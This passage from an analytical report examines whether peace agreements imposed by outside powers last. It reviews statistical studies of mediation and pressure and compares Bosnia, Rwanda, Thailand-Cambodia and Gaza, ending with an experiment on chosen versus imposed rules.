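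Beardsley (2021), in *Clarifying the mediation dilemma*, accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that survival curves make policymakers' choice clearer than hazard rates do and that gentler mediation does less for stability than his original analysis suggested. But he argued that ignoring changes in the hazard rate would give up important ways to test the theory. He also wrote that Ruhe and Volg had misstated some of his claims and that almost all the implications he originally explored still had support.

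Beardsley has good reason to focus on hazard rates. His theory concerns what happens as the mediator's influence wanes, and early success can keep a survival curve high even as the risk of failure grows. In the first example, an enforcer deciding whether to leave at the end of year two would want to know that the hazard was about to become twice that of the other group. But survival is more useful to a government deciding whether to apply pressure at all, because it measures the years of peace that the pressure would gain. The fragile settlements in the second example also show that a rising hazard alone can't confirm Beardsley's theory, since the hazard would look much the same if pressure merely delayed failures that were coming anyway.

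Ruhe and Volg's favourable result is also uncertain. They compare manipulation with no mediation, so if mediators tend to avoid the most hopeless crises, some of manipulation's advantage may come from that choice. But stronger mediators tend to take on harder disputes, which would make manipulation look less effective than it is. It isn't obvious which distortion is larger.

### Diplomatic, economic and military pressure

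Mediation research is also an imperfect guide to imposed agreements because what it calls manipulation includes rewards as well as threats. Pechenkina's *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (2019) is closer to the subject. It defines pressure as any threat or penalty that an outsider directs at one or both sides in a war to stop the fighting. Pechenkina collected original data on all cases of such pressure in a sample of ceasefires that began between 1914 and 2001, and sorted the cases by type.

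Pechenkina found that diplomatic pressure was associated with ceasefire breakdown and military pressure with longer peace, while economic pressure had no long-run effect. These results may explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether pressure shortens peace or makes no difference. If most of the pressure in a dataset is diplomatic, averaging across all types will make pressure in general look harmful, even though military pressure, the most severe type, is associated with longer peace.

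She argues that pressure leaves at least one side with worse terms than it thought it could win by fighting, which gives that side a reason to revise them. Whether it renegotiates or fights depends on how much another war would hurt it. Severe pressure makes war more harmful, so the dissatisfied side prefers to renegotiate formally, even when the two sides have trouble agreeing. Mild pressure creates the same dissatisfaction without making war much less attractive.

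In the running example, war is worth 50 to country A and the enforcer's terms give it 40. If A expects international condemnation to reduce the value of war by 12, fighting is worth 38 and A signs. A year later the world is paying less attention, and A expects condemnation to do only half as much damage. Fighting is now worth 44, so A goes back to war. If A had instead expected an outside army to reduce the value of war by 40, fighting would have been worth 10 at the time of signing. Even if A later thinks intervention is only half as likely, fighting is worth 30, which is still less than the 40 it gets under the agreement. A therefore has no reason to attack, though it still dislikes its share and has reason to ask for better terms. Peace after military pressure can last a long time even while the parties keep disputing what they signed.

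The finding on economic pressure is the hardest to interpret, because most instances coincided with diplomatic sanctions. Economic penalties might do little for long-term peace, or they might help while the accompanying diplomatic pressure does harm. The tariff threat against Thailand and Cambodia was unusually direct economic pressure, and open fighting resumed within five months, but one truce can't show which explanation is right.

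Pechenkina used matching to compare ceasefires made under pressure with the most similar ceasefires made without it, and all of her results held. This makes it less likely that the results merely reflect outside parties applying diplomatic pressure in wars that were going to restart anyway.

An enforcer's determination is hard to measure, though, so matching may not remove its influence. A government that threatens military action usually cares deeply about the conflict, so it is also more likely to keep watching after the ceasefire. Some of the longer peace that Pechenkina attributes to the severity of military pressure could come from that continued attention. If so, a distracted enforcer couldn't get the same result just by making a more frightening threat.

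### Talks that outsiders push for

*Words of War* (Min 2025) provides some of the most detailed recent evidence on what happens before warring states reach an agreement. Min recorded battles and negotiations for each day of 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, a total of 36,834 days. He compared days with and without talks, adjusting for lasting differences between wars and for whether fighting was already dying down.

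Negotiations overall were associated with 30% fewer active battles. The reduction was 43% when the belligerents had organised the talks themselves, but only 6%, not statistically distinguishable from zero, when the talks resulted from third-party efforts. This difference was significant. Min infers that belligerents who seek talks are more likely to want to stop fighting, and that those whom outsiders have brought into talks often don't.

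The 6% figure describes fighting during talks, so it can't show how long any resulting peace lasted. The third-party efforts it covers include invitations and appeals as well as threats. Min's analysis also holds formal ceasefires constant, so the estimated effect of talks excludes any reduction in fighting that outsiders achieve by securing a ceasefire. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, because just 9% of negotiations included a ceasefire.

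In Min's data, 52 rounds of negotiation ended in peace and 137 fell apart. Belligerents were negotiating on 11% of the days of war before 1945 and on 28% after, when the UN and other institutions made it much easier for outsiders to promote talks. But the later talks often failed to stop the fighting, and talks led by third parties were much weaker predictors of a war's end than talks the belligerents started themselves. Min compares two wars involving Greeks and Turks. In 1897, Greece and Turkey didn't negotiate until the fighting had clearly shown that Turkey was stronger. In the 1974 war over Cyprus, outsiders pressed hard for diplomacy and the parties talked constantly, but the fighting ended only after Turkey had made major territorial gains.

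Unsuccessful talks can also change the war. Min examined the sixty days before and after 143 negotiations that did not end the fighting. After the talks, battlefield results tended to shift in favour of the country that had been attacked, and they came closer to what the two sides' material strength would predict. The shift was largest after the first failed round. Randomly chosen periods showed no such change, so the passage of time probably does not fully explain it. Min argues that talks give a country caught unprepared a pause in which to mobilise.

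This creates a problem for an enforcer that wants lasting terms. If it forces the parties to talk early in a war, the pause in fighting may alter the balance of power that the terms have to fit. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice*, an article on Min's research, describes Israel and the Arab states using a ceasefire to rearm in secret for heavier fighting. A government that asks for talks may look weak, so asking without any prompting is a sign that it means to settle. A powerful outsider's demand for talks gives a sincere leader political cover to compromise, but IGCC's *Could a U.S. Peace Initiative Backfire in Ukraine?* points out that it also lets a government with no interest in peace attend without looking weak.

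In *Committing to Bargain*, Danneman (2013) starts from the same danger, that a government may ask for negotiations only to increase its fighting capacity, but sees mediation as something that can help peace talks start and succeed. The two views are compatible if mediators differ in how they respond to bad faith. Stalling is easy when an outsider brings both sides to a conference and then stops monitoring them. An outsider that watches for rearmament and punishes it makes stalling riskier, which might deter governments from entering talks insincerely.

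Min's work has also informed predictions about current wars. When the Trump administration was pressing Ukraine to accept a settlement with Russia, the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation article predicted that a ceasefire arranged by third parties then would be "unnatural", need massive outside involvement to enforce, and probably collapse over time. The reasoning was that Russia had some momentum after retaking Kursk, but uncertainty about European aid made the likely course of the war unclear. This forecast applies Werner and Yuen's idea to a new case and is not further evidence for it.

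### Why victors' settlements are poor evidence

People who defend pressure sometimes cite research on "imposed settlements". In *Settlements, Outcomes, and the Recurrence of Conflict*, Quackenbush and Venteicher (2008) used survival analysis to study how long peace lasted between pairs of states after 2,973 militarised disputes from 1816 to 2001. They found that imposed settlements were the most stable. Whether a dispute ended in victory or stalemate had no significant effect once they accounted for the type of settlement.

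These are settlements that a victor dictated to the other disputant, so their stability can't show how long agreements last when an outsider forces them on both sides. For those agreements, the finding may even imply the opposite. If two governments negotiate and sign a treaty because an outsider threatened them both, a researcher who asks only whether one side dictated the terms would probably classify it as negotiated. Some imposed agreements are therefore likely to be in the negotiated category, which proved less stable, but they aren't necessarily the ones that failed, since that category also includes many treaties signed without outside pressure.

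A follow-up study, *Not All Peace Years Are Created Equal* (Peterson and Quackenbush 2010), raises doubts about whether the recovery of trade might make an imposed agreement self-enforcing. It covers trade and renewed conflict between 1885 and 2000. Trade made renewed conflict less likely after settlements imposed by the victor. After negotiated settlements, and after disputes with no settlement, trade had opposing effects that cancelled out. An enforcer therefore can't rely on trade alone to gradually replace its threats.

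### What the studies support together

| Study | What it compares | Main finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werner and Yuen | Ceasefires with and without outside pressure | Ceasefires under pressure fail more often | Very broad category of pressure |
| Beardsley and colleagues | Mediation styles in crises, 1918–2001 | Manipulation wins agreements; facilitation does more to reduce tension | Gentle mediators may get easier crises |
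| Beardsley (2008) | Mediation in crises, 1918–2001 | Early gains, less durable agreements later | Later failures may only be postponed ones |
| Ruhe and Volg | Published crisis evidence, re-examined | More stability after manipulation, fading over several years | Mediators may avoid hopeless crises |
| Gartner | Directive mediation, adjusted for harder disputes | Durable agreements | Depends on measuring difficulty well |
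| Pechenkina | Matched ceasefires, 1914–2001 | Diplomatic pressure: breakdown. Economic: no long-run effect. Military: longer peace | Enforcer's determination is hard to measure |
| Min | Days of fighting in 92 wars, 1823–2003 | 6% fewer battles in talks outsiders arranged, 43% in talks belligerents arranged | Measures fighting during talks, not lasting peace |
| Quackenbush and Venteicher | 2,973 disputes between states, 1816–2001 | Imposed settlements last longest | Concerns victors' settlements |

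The evidence is fairly strong that pressure can stop a conflict for a while, and that its benefit fades. Even Ruhe and Volg, the most favourable of the crisis researchers, find no clear advantage after several years. It is much less certain that agreements made under pressure end up worse than those the parties would have reached alone. Beardsley thinks they do, as do Werner and Yuen, but Gartner's correction for harder disputes and Pechenkina's result for military pressure suggest otherwise.

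The case for preferring gentle mediation has weakened since 2006. Ruhe and Volg found that gentle mediation made no difference to stability, and Beardsley accepted that his earlier estimate had been too high. An enforcer that reduces its pressure in the hope of a more durable peace may therefore get no agreement, or one that lasts no longer than if it had stayed away.

Pechenkina's study is the most useful for judging a particular threat, because it separates pressure by type and addresses selection directly. Her results count most clearly against pressure strong enough to get a signature but too weak to impose serious consequences for a later breach. It is uncertain whether they hold for present-day conflicts, because her ceasefires and nearly all the other cases in these studies date from 2003 or earlier and involve wars or disputes between states. *Does flexibility promote the implementation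 of civil war ceasefire agreements?* uses a newer dataset on civil wars and finds that third-party enforcement clauses seem to go with fewer violations, but that this association disappears when the analysis accounts for provisions that make an agreement more flexible.

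## Why did some imposed peace deals hold and others break?

This section compares four cases: the Dayton Accords in Bosnia, the Arusha Accords in Rwanda, the truces between Thailand and Cambodia, and the ceasefire in Gaza. Individual cases can show how an agreement fails, which averages over dozens of ceasefires can't. Outsiders pushed hard for a deal in all four, but the cases differ in what those outsiders threatened or offered, how far the terms were from what the parties would have accepted alone, who enforced the terms afterwards, and what happened once outsiders turned their attention elsewhere.

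### Bosnia: thirty years with an enforcer

The Bosnian War began in 1992 and killed about 100,000 people. Beardsley notes that mediators with too little leverage repeatedly failed to end it. In August and September 1995, NATO bombed Bosnian Serb positions while Croatian and Bosnian government troops took territory. Slobodan Milošević, the president of Serbia, also had reason to settle because a deal would end the UN sanctions that had wrecked his country's economy. He negotiated for the Bosnian Serbs at an air base in Dayton, Ohio, and the parties signed the accords in December.

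Some of the Dayton agreement's terms were close to what the war had already decided. The agreement kept Bosnia as one country but divided it into two largely self-governing parts, with 49% of the land going to the Serb part, Republika Srpska, and 51% to a federation of Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims) and Croats. Serb forces had held about 70% of the land for most of the war, but only roughly half by the time of the talks. The constitutional terms were much further from what the parties wanted. Many Serb leaders wanted to leave Bosnia, while most Bosniak leaders wanted a strong central government. The bargaining model would predict that the dividing line needed little enforcement and the shared state a great deal, and this is roughly what happened. Nobody has gone back to war over the line, but Serb leaders have disputed the central state's authority ever since.

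About 60,000 NATO-led troops enforced the Dayton agreement at first. The force shrank as the danger of fighting receded, and in 2004 the EU took over with about 7,000 troops. Dayton also created a High Representative, a foreign official who oversees the civilian side of the agreement. In 1997 the governments supervising the peace agreed that this official could impose laws and dismiss politicians who obstructed the accords, which gave the enforcer a threat it could use repeatedly. High Representatives have since imposed a national flag and common licence plates, and in 1999 one dismissed Nikola Poplašen, the president of Republika Srpska.

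The most serious recent test began in 2023, when Milorad Dodik, then president of Republika Srpska, signed laws meant to block the High Representative's decisions there. In February 2025 Bosnia's state court sentenced him to a year in prison and banned him from politics for six years. Republika Srpska's assembly responded by barring the state's police and courts from its territory, and the EU sent extra troops. An appeals court upheld the verdict in August, and Dodik lost office. In October the assembly repealed several of the laws and the United States lifted its sanctions on him. In November his ally Siniša Karan narrowly won the election to replace him. The crisis passed without fighting, and the outsiders relied much more on courts and sanctions than on soldiers.

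Dayton ended the war in Bosnia, but outsiders still enforce the peace three decades later and may always be needed. Beardsley thinks the outside pressure was justified because it stopped a humanitarian disaster, though he wrote in 2013 that Bosnia was still on "a razor's edge" and that Dayton was no model for building a self-enforcing peace. Thirty years without war is a very large gain if the alternative was more of the war. Nobody knows whether the peace could survive without an enforcer, since the outsiders have never tried leaving. The High Representative's powers may even make Bosnia more dependent on them, because a politician who expects an outsider to impose an unpopular compromise has little reason to make it himself.

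### Rwanda: a promise without a force behind it

Rwanda's civil war began in 1990, when the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a rebel group made up mostly of exiles from the Tutsi minority, invaded from Uganda. Members of the Hutu majority controlled the government. In August 1993, after more than a year of talks in Arusha, Tanzania, the two sides agreed to share power and merge their armies. Beardsley attributes the agreement to substantial outside pressure and the promise of a peacekeeping force to guarantee the peace.

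The terms of Rwanda's 1993 Arusha Accords reflected the military balance better than the country's politics. An offensive in February 1993 had shown that the rebels were stronger than the army, and the accords gave them 40% of the soldiers' posts and half of the officers' posts in the new force. Many Hutu officers and soldiers therefore stood to lose their posts. The Coalition for the Defence of the Republic, an extremist Hutu party, got no place in the transitional government. Others in the president's circle took part in the process but regarded the terms as a surrender.

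Enforcement was weak from the start. The Security Council took two months to authorise a force of about 2,500, which had few heavy weapons and a mandate mainly to monitor. Beardsley describes how the mediators became less involved once the parties had signed, and how the peacekeepers were slower and weaker than expected. Implementation stalled, which gave Hutu militias a chance to establish their dominance.

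On 6 April 1994 unknown attackers shot down the Rwandan president's plane, and extremists began killing Tutsi and moderate Hutu politicians within hours. They also murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers. An informant had warned the UN commander in January that extremists planned to kill Belgian troops so that Belgium would withdraw, which it did. Two weeks into the killing, the Security Council voted to cut the UN force to 270. The genocide killed at least 500,000 people in about a hundred days.

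Beardsley argues that outsiders used too much leverage in Rwanda. The civil war before the accords had been far less dangerous to civilians than the genocide that followed, so in his view there was no humanitarian emergency to justify pushing so hard. But one could equally say that the outsiders used too little force after the signing. Beardsley's diagnosis implies that an enforcer should hold back unless it is sure it can follow through, while the alternative implies that it should send a proper army.

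How much harm the pressure did is also uncertain. Extremists had organised massacres of Tutsi since 1990, so a longer war might have ended in genocide too. The accords may still deserve blame because they threatened the extremists with a loss of power while leaving them armed and almost unopposed. That combination was probably worse than either a deal backed by a serious force or no deal.

Political scientists call people who wreck a peace agreement "spoilers", and a common suggestion is to bring them into the talks. In Rwanda this might not have solved the problem, since a party that rejected power-sharing could have blocked it from inside the government. A deal can also survive when spoilers are excluded, as Dayton did. The Bosnian Serb leaders Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić, whom a UN tribunal had indicted for war crimes, did not take part in the talks. But Milošević could put pressure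 on their followers, and 60,000 soldiers arrived to deal with anyone who resisted. In Rwanda the excluded extremists had armed followers and allies in the army, and they faced no comparable force.

### Thailand and Cambodia: one dispute, three agreements

The tariff threat of July 2025 stopped the fighting between Thailand and Cambodia but did not settle their dispute over parts of an 800-kilometre border that rests on a French colonial map from 1907. In October the two countries signed a fuller accord in Malaysia, with Trump present, but an intense propaganda war and sporadic violence across the border continued, according to Observador's *Trump anuncia renovar de tréguas entre Tailândia e Camboja* (2025). Heavy fighting resumed in early December.

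This time American pressure did not stop the fighting. On 12 December Trump said that he had spoken to both leaders and that they had agreed to cease all shooting that evening. The fighting went on for another two weeks, and Dawn's *Thailand and Cambodia sign truce to halt fierce border conflict* reported that neither Trump nor the Malaysian prime minister had managed to arrange a new ceasefire. The enforcer was therefore still paying attention when the agreement collapsed. Trump may have already used his best leverage, since both countries had their trade deals. Each government may also have expected to gain more from fighting than it had in July. These explanations are hard to tell apart, and both may be true.

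The December fighting lasted three weeks, compared with five days in July. One Dawn report counted at least 101 deaths, while another, *Thailand, Cambodia agree to truce after weeks of clashes*, counted at least 47. The lower figure matches the official tallies of 25 Thai soldiers, one Thai civilian and 21 Cambodian civilians. Cambodia had reported no military deaths, which is hard to believe after weeks of air strikes and artillery fire.

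The truce of 27 December came about differently from the one in July. Foreign ministers from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, held a special meeting, then Thai and Cambodian officials negotiated for three days at a border checkpoint. China and other outside powers also pressed for a settlement, but Dawn's reports mention nothing like the July tariff threat. The terms were modest and easy to check. Both armies would stay where they were, ASEAN observers would watch them, and the defence ministers would keep in direct contact. Thailand would return 18 captured Cambodian soldiers once the ceasefire had held for 72 hours. The truce left the border itself to existing joint bodies.

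That truce was still in place in November 2026, according to Chiang Rai Times' *Thailand-Cambodia Conflict* (2026), which calls it fragile. By then it had lasted more than twice as long as the July truce. But it has led to little else. The border had been closed to people and goods since June 2025, and the Thai prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, said in 2026 that he could not say when it would reopen, according to Thai PBS World's *Thai-Cambodian border to remain closed for foreseeable future*. He also claimed that economic indicators had improved since the closure. Trade can hardly be keeping the peace. In May Thailand also withdrew from a 2001 memorandum that had set the framework for talks on the two countries' claims at sea.

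Cambodia has complained repeatedly that Thailand isn't keeping its side of the agreement. Cambodian officials said that Thailand had postponed boundary talks several times, citing its elections and the formation of a new government, according to *Cambodia Urges Thailand to Resume Joint Border Demarcation Work Through JBC Mechanism* (2026), from the Cambodian state news agency, Agence Kampuchea Presse. In the agency's *Cambodian Minister Urges Thailand to Honour Ceasefire Joint Statement* (2026), Cambodia's information minister said that by August more than 20,000 Cambodians could not return home, and he blamed Thai troops for staying on Cambodian land. A Thai general replied that troops should remain in the positions the two sides had agreed in December, and the minister answered that a ceasefire is not a boundary treaty. These are mostly Cambodian accounts, but both sides' statements show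 that they disagree about what the truce allows.

The December truce may have lasted longer because the two sides negotiated it themselves, which would fit Min's findings about talks that belligerents arrange. It may also have lasted because three weeks of fighting had shown who was stronger. Cambodia faced a much better-armed opponent, so it would have little ability to attack. If Cambodia's complaints are accurate, Thailand holds ground that it wanted, so it would have little reason to attack. The truce would then be partly a victor's settlement. Because a weaker party has more use for an outside enforcer, this would also explain why Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, was the one to announce in November that Trump was willing to keep supporting a peaceful resolution (The Star, *Cambodian PM Manet shares Trump’s pledge for continued US support*, 2026).

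### Gaza: the quick exchange and the slow one

The ceasefire between Israel and Hamas took effect on 10 October 2025, two years into the war in Gaza. Trump had given Hamas a few days to accept his 20-point plan and threatened much worse if it refused. He also had leverage over Israel, which depends on American weapons and diplomatic support. In November the UN Security Council endorsed the plan by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining (United Nations, *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza, Adopting Resolution 2803 (2025)*, 2025). The resolution welcomed the Board of Peace, a body Trump set up to oversee the transition, and authorised an international force.

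The parties carried out the steps they could finish quickly. Hamas returned the hostages, Israel released prisoners and scaled back its major operations, and more aid came in. The plan deferred the questions the war had been about. Hamas was to disarm, Israeli troops were to withdraw, and a committee of Palestinian technocrats was to govern under the Board's supervision. Arab News' *Who will really govern Gaza as Israel clears limited multinational force?* reported that the benchmarks and timetable linking withdrawal to disarmament still had to be negotiated. The resolution set no date for handing Gaza to the Palestinian Authority.

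A year later, the dispute is mainly about the order of disarmament and withdrawal. On 30 July 2026, Hamas and other factions accepted a 15-point road map under which they would disarm in stages while Israeli troops withdrew in stages. An independent mechanism would verify each step before the next began. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, rejected the road map on 9 August and insisted on complete disarmament before any withdrawal, according to Yeni Safak's *Hamas says Israel's ISF approval must not distract from ceasefire*.

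Invented numbers can show the reasoning behind a staged exchange. Suppose each side would lose 60 by carrying out its half of the deal and gain 100 from the other side's half, for a net gain of 40. If one side has to do everything first, it risks losing 60 for nothing, because the other can save 60 by doing nothing in return. If they divide the exchange into ten equal steps, whoever goes first risks only 6 at a time. An enforcer can then make cheating unattractive at each step with an expected penalty of just over 6, instead of just over 60.

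In practice, though, the steps are not equal. A group can hand over its oldest rifles first and keep what matters most until the end, so Israel could withdraw from much territory and still face an armed Hamas. Hamas's leader, Khalil al-Hayya, gave Israel further reason for doubt when he said in November that the group remained committed to "the project of jihad", according to The Times of Israel's *Top Board of Peace envoy* (2026). Hamas, in turn, fears that if it disarms completely while Israeli troops hold more than half of Gaza, it will have no way to make them leave. It has already given up the hostages, who were probably its strongest leverage over Israel.

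The enforcer has pressed both sides, but unevenly over time. Israel's security cabinet reportedly approved a limited deployment of the international force in July 2026, but Netanyahu put it on hold under pressure from far-right ministers. On 24 November Nickolay Mladenov, the Board's envoy for Gaza, reportedly warned Netanyahu that the Board would hand back its mandate if Israel didn't meet its commitments. Five days later the cabinet approved a pilot deployment. Lucy Kurtzer-Ellenbogen of the Middle East Institute told Arab News that whatever leeway Washington had given Israel before Israel's October election seemed to be running out. If she is right, enforcement had depended on the Israeli election calendar.

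Arab News' *Collapse of Gaza ceasefire would leave no peace plan to return to* reported that Mladenov told the Security Council there would be no plan to go back to if the ceasefire collapsed. This was an unusual threat, because he was threatening to stop enforcing the deal. It can work only on a government that would miss the Board more than it resents it. The argument is strong for a party that fears another full war but weak for one that thinks it would win.

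The force is still mostly a plan. Its American commander said on 3 December that he was ready to receive up to 500 troops around Rafah, in southern Gaza, within 60 days, according to JNS's *ISF chief says ready to receive up to 500 troops*. The long-term target is 20,000. Israel has described the force's mission as disarming Hamas, but Kobi Michael, a researcher at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, doubts that any country will fight Hamas to do it. Israel also has not approved the entry of the technocratic committee or the new police, and the Board can't carry out its disarmament plan without them.

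The ceasefire has held in the sense that full-scale war has not resumed, but Mladenov said that Israeli strikes continued daily and that Hamas had not ended its militant activity. Gaza's Health Ministry, which Hamas controls, counted 1,705 people killed in Israeli attacks between the start of the ceasefire and 26 November 2026, according to Yeni Safak's *At least 19 Palestinians dead, 48 injured in Gaza despite ceasefire*. Israel says it strikes militants in response to violations. Netanyahu blames Hamas for the delays, according to *Board of Peace officials are briefing Trump and UN on Gaza developments* (Lee and Magdy, 2026), while the American ambassador to the UN told the Security Council that both sides had to do more.

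### Pressure to sign and help afterwards

| Agreement | Pressure or offer | Terms | Enforcement after signing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia, 1995 | Bombing; end of sanctions | Land division close to the front lines; shared state far from the parties' aims | 60,000 troops, then smaller forces and a High Representative | No return to war; shared state still in dispute |
| Rwanda, 1993 | Outside pressure; promised peacekeepers | Close to the military balance; intolerable to Hutu extremists | About 2,500 peacekeepers, later 270 | Genocide after eight months |
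| Thailand and Cambodia, July and October 2025 | Tariff threat; trade deals | Border left open | Mostly further diplomacy | Heavy fighting in December |
| Thailand and Cambodia, December 2025 | Regional diplomacy | Troops stay in place; border left open | ASEAN observers and direct military contacts | In place eleven months later; border closed |
| Gaza, 2025 | American pressure on both sides | Hostages first; disarmament and withdrawal deferred | Board of Peace; outside force not yet deployed | No full-scale war; near-daily strikes |

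An outside power can pressure the parties to sign an agreement, enforce it afterward, or do both. Bosnia got a great deal of both, while Rwanda got pressure to sign but only weak enforcement.

The political scientist Barbara Walter, whose work Beardsley draws on, argues that peace agreements in civil wars usually lack enforcement after signing. She studied civil wars that began between 1940 and 1992 and found that 62% of negotiations produced a signed agreement, but the parties never implemented almost half of them. Negotiations almost always succeeded when an outsider helped to enforce or verify the terms, but without that help they almost always failed, whatever the parties' goals, ideology or ethnicity.

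Her explanation is that ending a civil war requires people to disarm. Two countries can make peace and keep their armies, but a government and a rebel group have to end up in one state with one army. During the merger, each side becomes less able to survive a surprise attack or to punish the other for cheating. Suppose country A in the earlier example is now a government with a 60% chance of winning. War is worth 50 to it and the agreement gives it 60, so it has no reason to fight. Then the rebels hand in their weapons, and its chance of winning rises to 90%. War is now worth 80, and only an expected penalty of at least 20 will keep the government to the terms. Once former rebels hold enough posts in a joint army to defend themselves, the government's chance of winning falls back to 60% and the penalty is no longer necessary.

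On this account, a guarantee can be temporary as long as it covers the dangerous period. The rebels also have to believe in it beforehand, or they will refuse to disarm. Walter found that the parties were most likely to sign and implement a settlement if an outsider guaranteed their security and the treaty promised each a share of political, military or territorial control.

Walter checked whether outsiders offer guarantees mostly where peace is already likely. She found surprisingly few significant links between guarantees and the other factors she had measured that might have produced peace anyway. Rwanda, one of her detailed case studies, also shows that a guarantee on paper is not enough. The accords promised peacekeepers, but the extremists could see how few had come.

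Her argument applies much better to Gaza than to Thailand and Cambodia, neither of which has to disarm. If Hamas disarmed, it would lose its means of enforcing the rest of the deal, so it wants protection or an Israeli withdrawal in return. The outside force that might provide some protection has barely begun to form.

### Rewards that depend on compliance

A guarantor doesn't necessarily have to fight. *How Does International Intervention Work to Secure Peace Settlements After Civil Conflicts?* (Matanock and Lichtenheld, 2022) examined UN peacekeeping missions between 1989 and 2012 and found that military coercion was neither common nor necessary for peace. Some missions used conditional incentives, which are political, economic or legal benefits that a party receives only if it complies with the peace process. These missions were consistently associated with a lower risk of renewed war,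 whether or not the UN had also authorised them to use force.

In El Salvador in 1992, for example, the FMLN, a left-wing rebel group, could become a legal political party only by demobilising its fighters. This gave the group a reason to disarm, and gave the government some assurance that the group would not campaign for office with an army behind it. An outsider can also pay aid in instalments, so that the recipient still has a reason to comply after the first payment.

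This finding is compatible with Pechenkina's result that military pressure was followed by longer peace than diplomatic pressure. She studied threats meant to stop wars, mostly before the parties had agreed to anything, while UN missions usually arrive after the parties have signed an agreement and invited them in. Bosnia fits both findings. Bombing helped to get the agreement, and enforcers later relied increasingly on dismissals, court rulings and sanctions. But foreign troops were still in the country, so it is difficult to say how well the nonmilitary methods would have worked alone.

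Matanock and Lichtenheld also controlled for the selection effects they could observe, but missions may offer conditional rewards mainly to parties already willing to cooperate. Offering Rwanda's extremists a legal party in return for disarming, for example, would have achieved little. Some of the association could therefore reflect easier cases.

The Gaza plan offers large-scale rebuilding as a reward for verified progress on disarmament. Donors have pledged $17 billion to the Board of Peace, which has called in about $280 million. The design has two weaknesses. Civilians need the rebuilding most, but they can't order Hamas to disarm. And Israel, the other party to the agreement, controls what enters Gaza, so the Board can't deliver the reward without Israel's cooperation.

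Beardsley suggests that outsiders who have pushed hard for a deal can reduce the risk that it later breaks down by sending peacekeepers, who keep up the pressure, and by helping to build institutions that give each important group its own reason to prefer peace. He is not very hopeful about peacekeeping. It is expensive, and much of the burden falls on rich countries that another war would hardly affect, so few are willing to stay indefinitely.

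### What four cases can prove

Four cases chosen because they are interesting are a poor basis for general laws. Bosnia had a larger force than Rwanda, but it also had exhausted armies, front lines that largely separated the groups, and a neighbouring president who could put pressure on one side. Any of these might explain why its peace lasted. With so few cases and so many differences between them, it is possible to find support for almost any theory.

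The size of the force partly reflects how much the governments sending it cared about the outcome. NATO governments sent 60,000 troops to Bosnia because they cared about a war in Europe that threatened the alliance's credibility, and the same concern kept them watching for years. In Rwanda, governments cared so little that ten deaths were enough to start a withdrawal. Even 60,000 soldiers might not have produced the Bosnian result there, because governments that indifferent might have brought them home too.

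Individual cases are useful for ruling out simple claims. Bosnia shows that peace made under heavy pressure does not always collapse within a few years. Rwanda shows that promising peacekeepers is not enough, and Thailand and Cambodia show that an agreement can fail while its enforcer is still talking to both leaders. Cases also reveal the order of events, which statistics often hide. In Rwanda, the delay in deploying peacekeepers came before the militias' rise, as one would expect if weak enforcement had allowed it.

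The two recent cases are weaker evidence than the older ones. The Gaza ceasefire is a little over a year old, and the latest truce between Thailand and Cambodia is slightly younger. Eight months after the Arusha accords were signed, the absence of full-scale war did not show that they were working. Both truces also still have Trump's attention, so neither has yet had to last without its most powerful outside backer.

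## Does being forced to comply make people resist?

A government may break an imposed agreement because it dislikes the terms or because it resents being forced to accept them. The bargaining model covers only the first reason. In the earlier example, an expected penalty of 10 was enough to hold country A to a share of 40. If A also minds being forced as much as it would mind losing another 6, the penalty has to be 16. This extra resistance, caused by the pressure itself, is backlash. Better terms would remove the first reason, but reducing backlash may require giving A a say in the rule or pressing it in a different way.

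In historical cases, it is rarely possible to tell whether people resisted because they were forced or because they disliked the terms. Interwar Germany resented and secretly evaded limits on its army that were both harsh and dictated. Governments that choose an agreement freely also tend to choose terms they like, so they would probably comply more even if nobody minded being forced. In an experiment, researchers can separate the two causes by keeping the terms the same and deciding at random which participants choose them and which have them imposed.

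### The same fine, chosen or imposed

In an experiment reported in *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) had 276 students at Brown University play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. If both cooperated, each earned 50 points, and if both defected, each earned 40. A student who defected against a cooperator earned 60 and left the other with 10. Each student therefore earned more by defecting, whatever the partner did, although both earned more if they both cooperated than if they both defected. The students played ten rounds in groups of four, with a partner chosen at random from the group each round, and cooperation fell from 32% to 7%.

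Each group then voted on a fine of 12 points for anyone who defected against a cooperator. A computer chose at random whether to count the group's votes. If it did not count them, it also chose at random whether to introduce the fine. The students learned whether the fine applied and whether their votes had decided this, then played ten more rounds.

In the next round, 72% of students cooperated where their group had chosen the fine, compared with 50% where the computer had imposed it. Some of this gap arises because groups that vote for a fine contain more people who want to cooperate. It is fairer to compare students who voted the same way. Among those who had voted for the fine, 82% cooperated when the vote brought it in and 58% when the computer imposed it. The payoffs were identical, so this difference must come from how the fine was introduced. It stayed between 20 and 32 percentage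 points in the remaining rounds, though the estimates are imprecise.

This is weaker evidence of backlash than it first appears. The imposed fine still worked, since only 15% of students cooperated where the computer had decided against a fine. Students who had voted against the fine were almost exactly as likely to cooperate when the computer imposed it (42%) as when their own group had outvoted them. The experiment shows that a chosen rule can work better than an imposed one, but not that imposing a rule does harm. Because the computer chose at random, the experiment also leaves out resentment of the motives behind an imposed rule, which matters in real disputes.

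The vote may have helped by changing what the students expected of each other. Even with the fine, cooperating earned a student only 2 points more than defecting if the partner cooperated, and 30 points less if the partner defected. A student who cared only about points should have cooperated only if at least 94% sure that the partner would too. A fine the group had chosen may have made cooperation seem the obvious thing to do. Dal Bó and colleagues also report that the effect did not come only from what the result revealed about how others had voted.

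*The Democracy Effect* reanalyzed the same data with a different method and confirmed the result. But it found no such effect in another experiment, in which students worked at a task and nobody's earnings depended on anyone else's effort. If people generally tried less hard under rules they had no say in, the effect should have appeared there too. One null result can't settle this, but it suggests that having a say matters most when each party's best choice depends on what the others do. Armies keeping a ceasefire and competing AI developers under a common safety rule are both in that position.

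Asking for consent also risks refusal. Of the 152 students whose votes counted, 80 ended up without the fine, and only 18% of those cooperated. Although the fine worked better when it was chosen than when it was imposed, cooperation among all 152 was 43%, lower than the 50% under the imposed fine.

### Penalties too weak to deter

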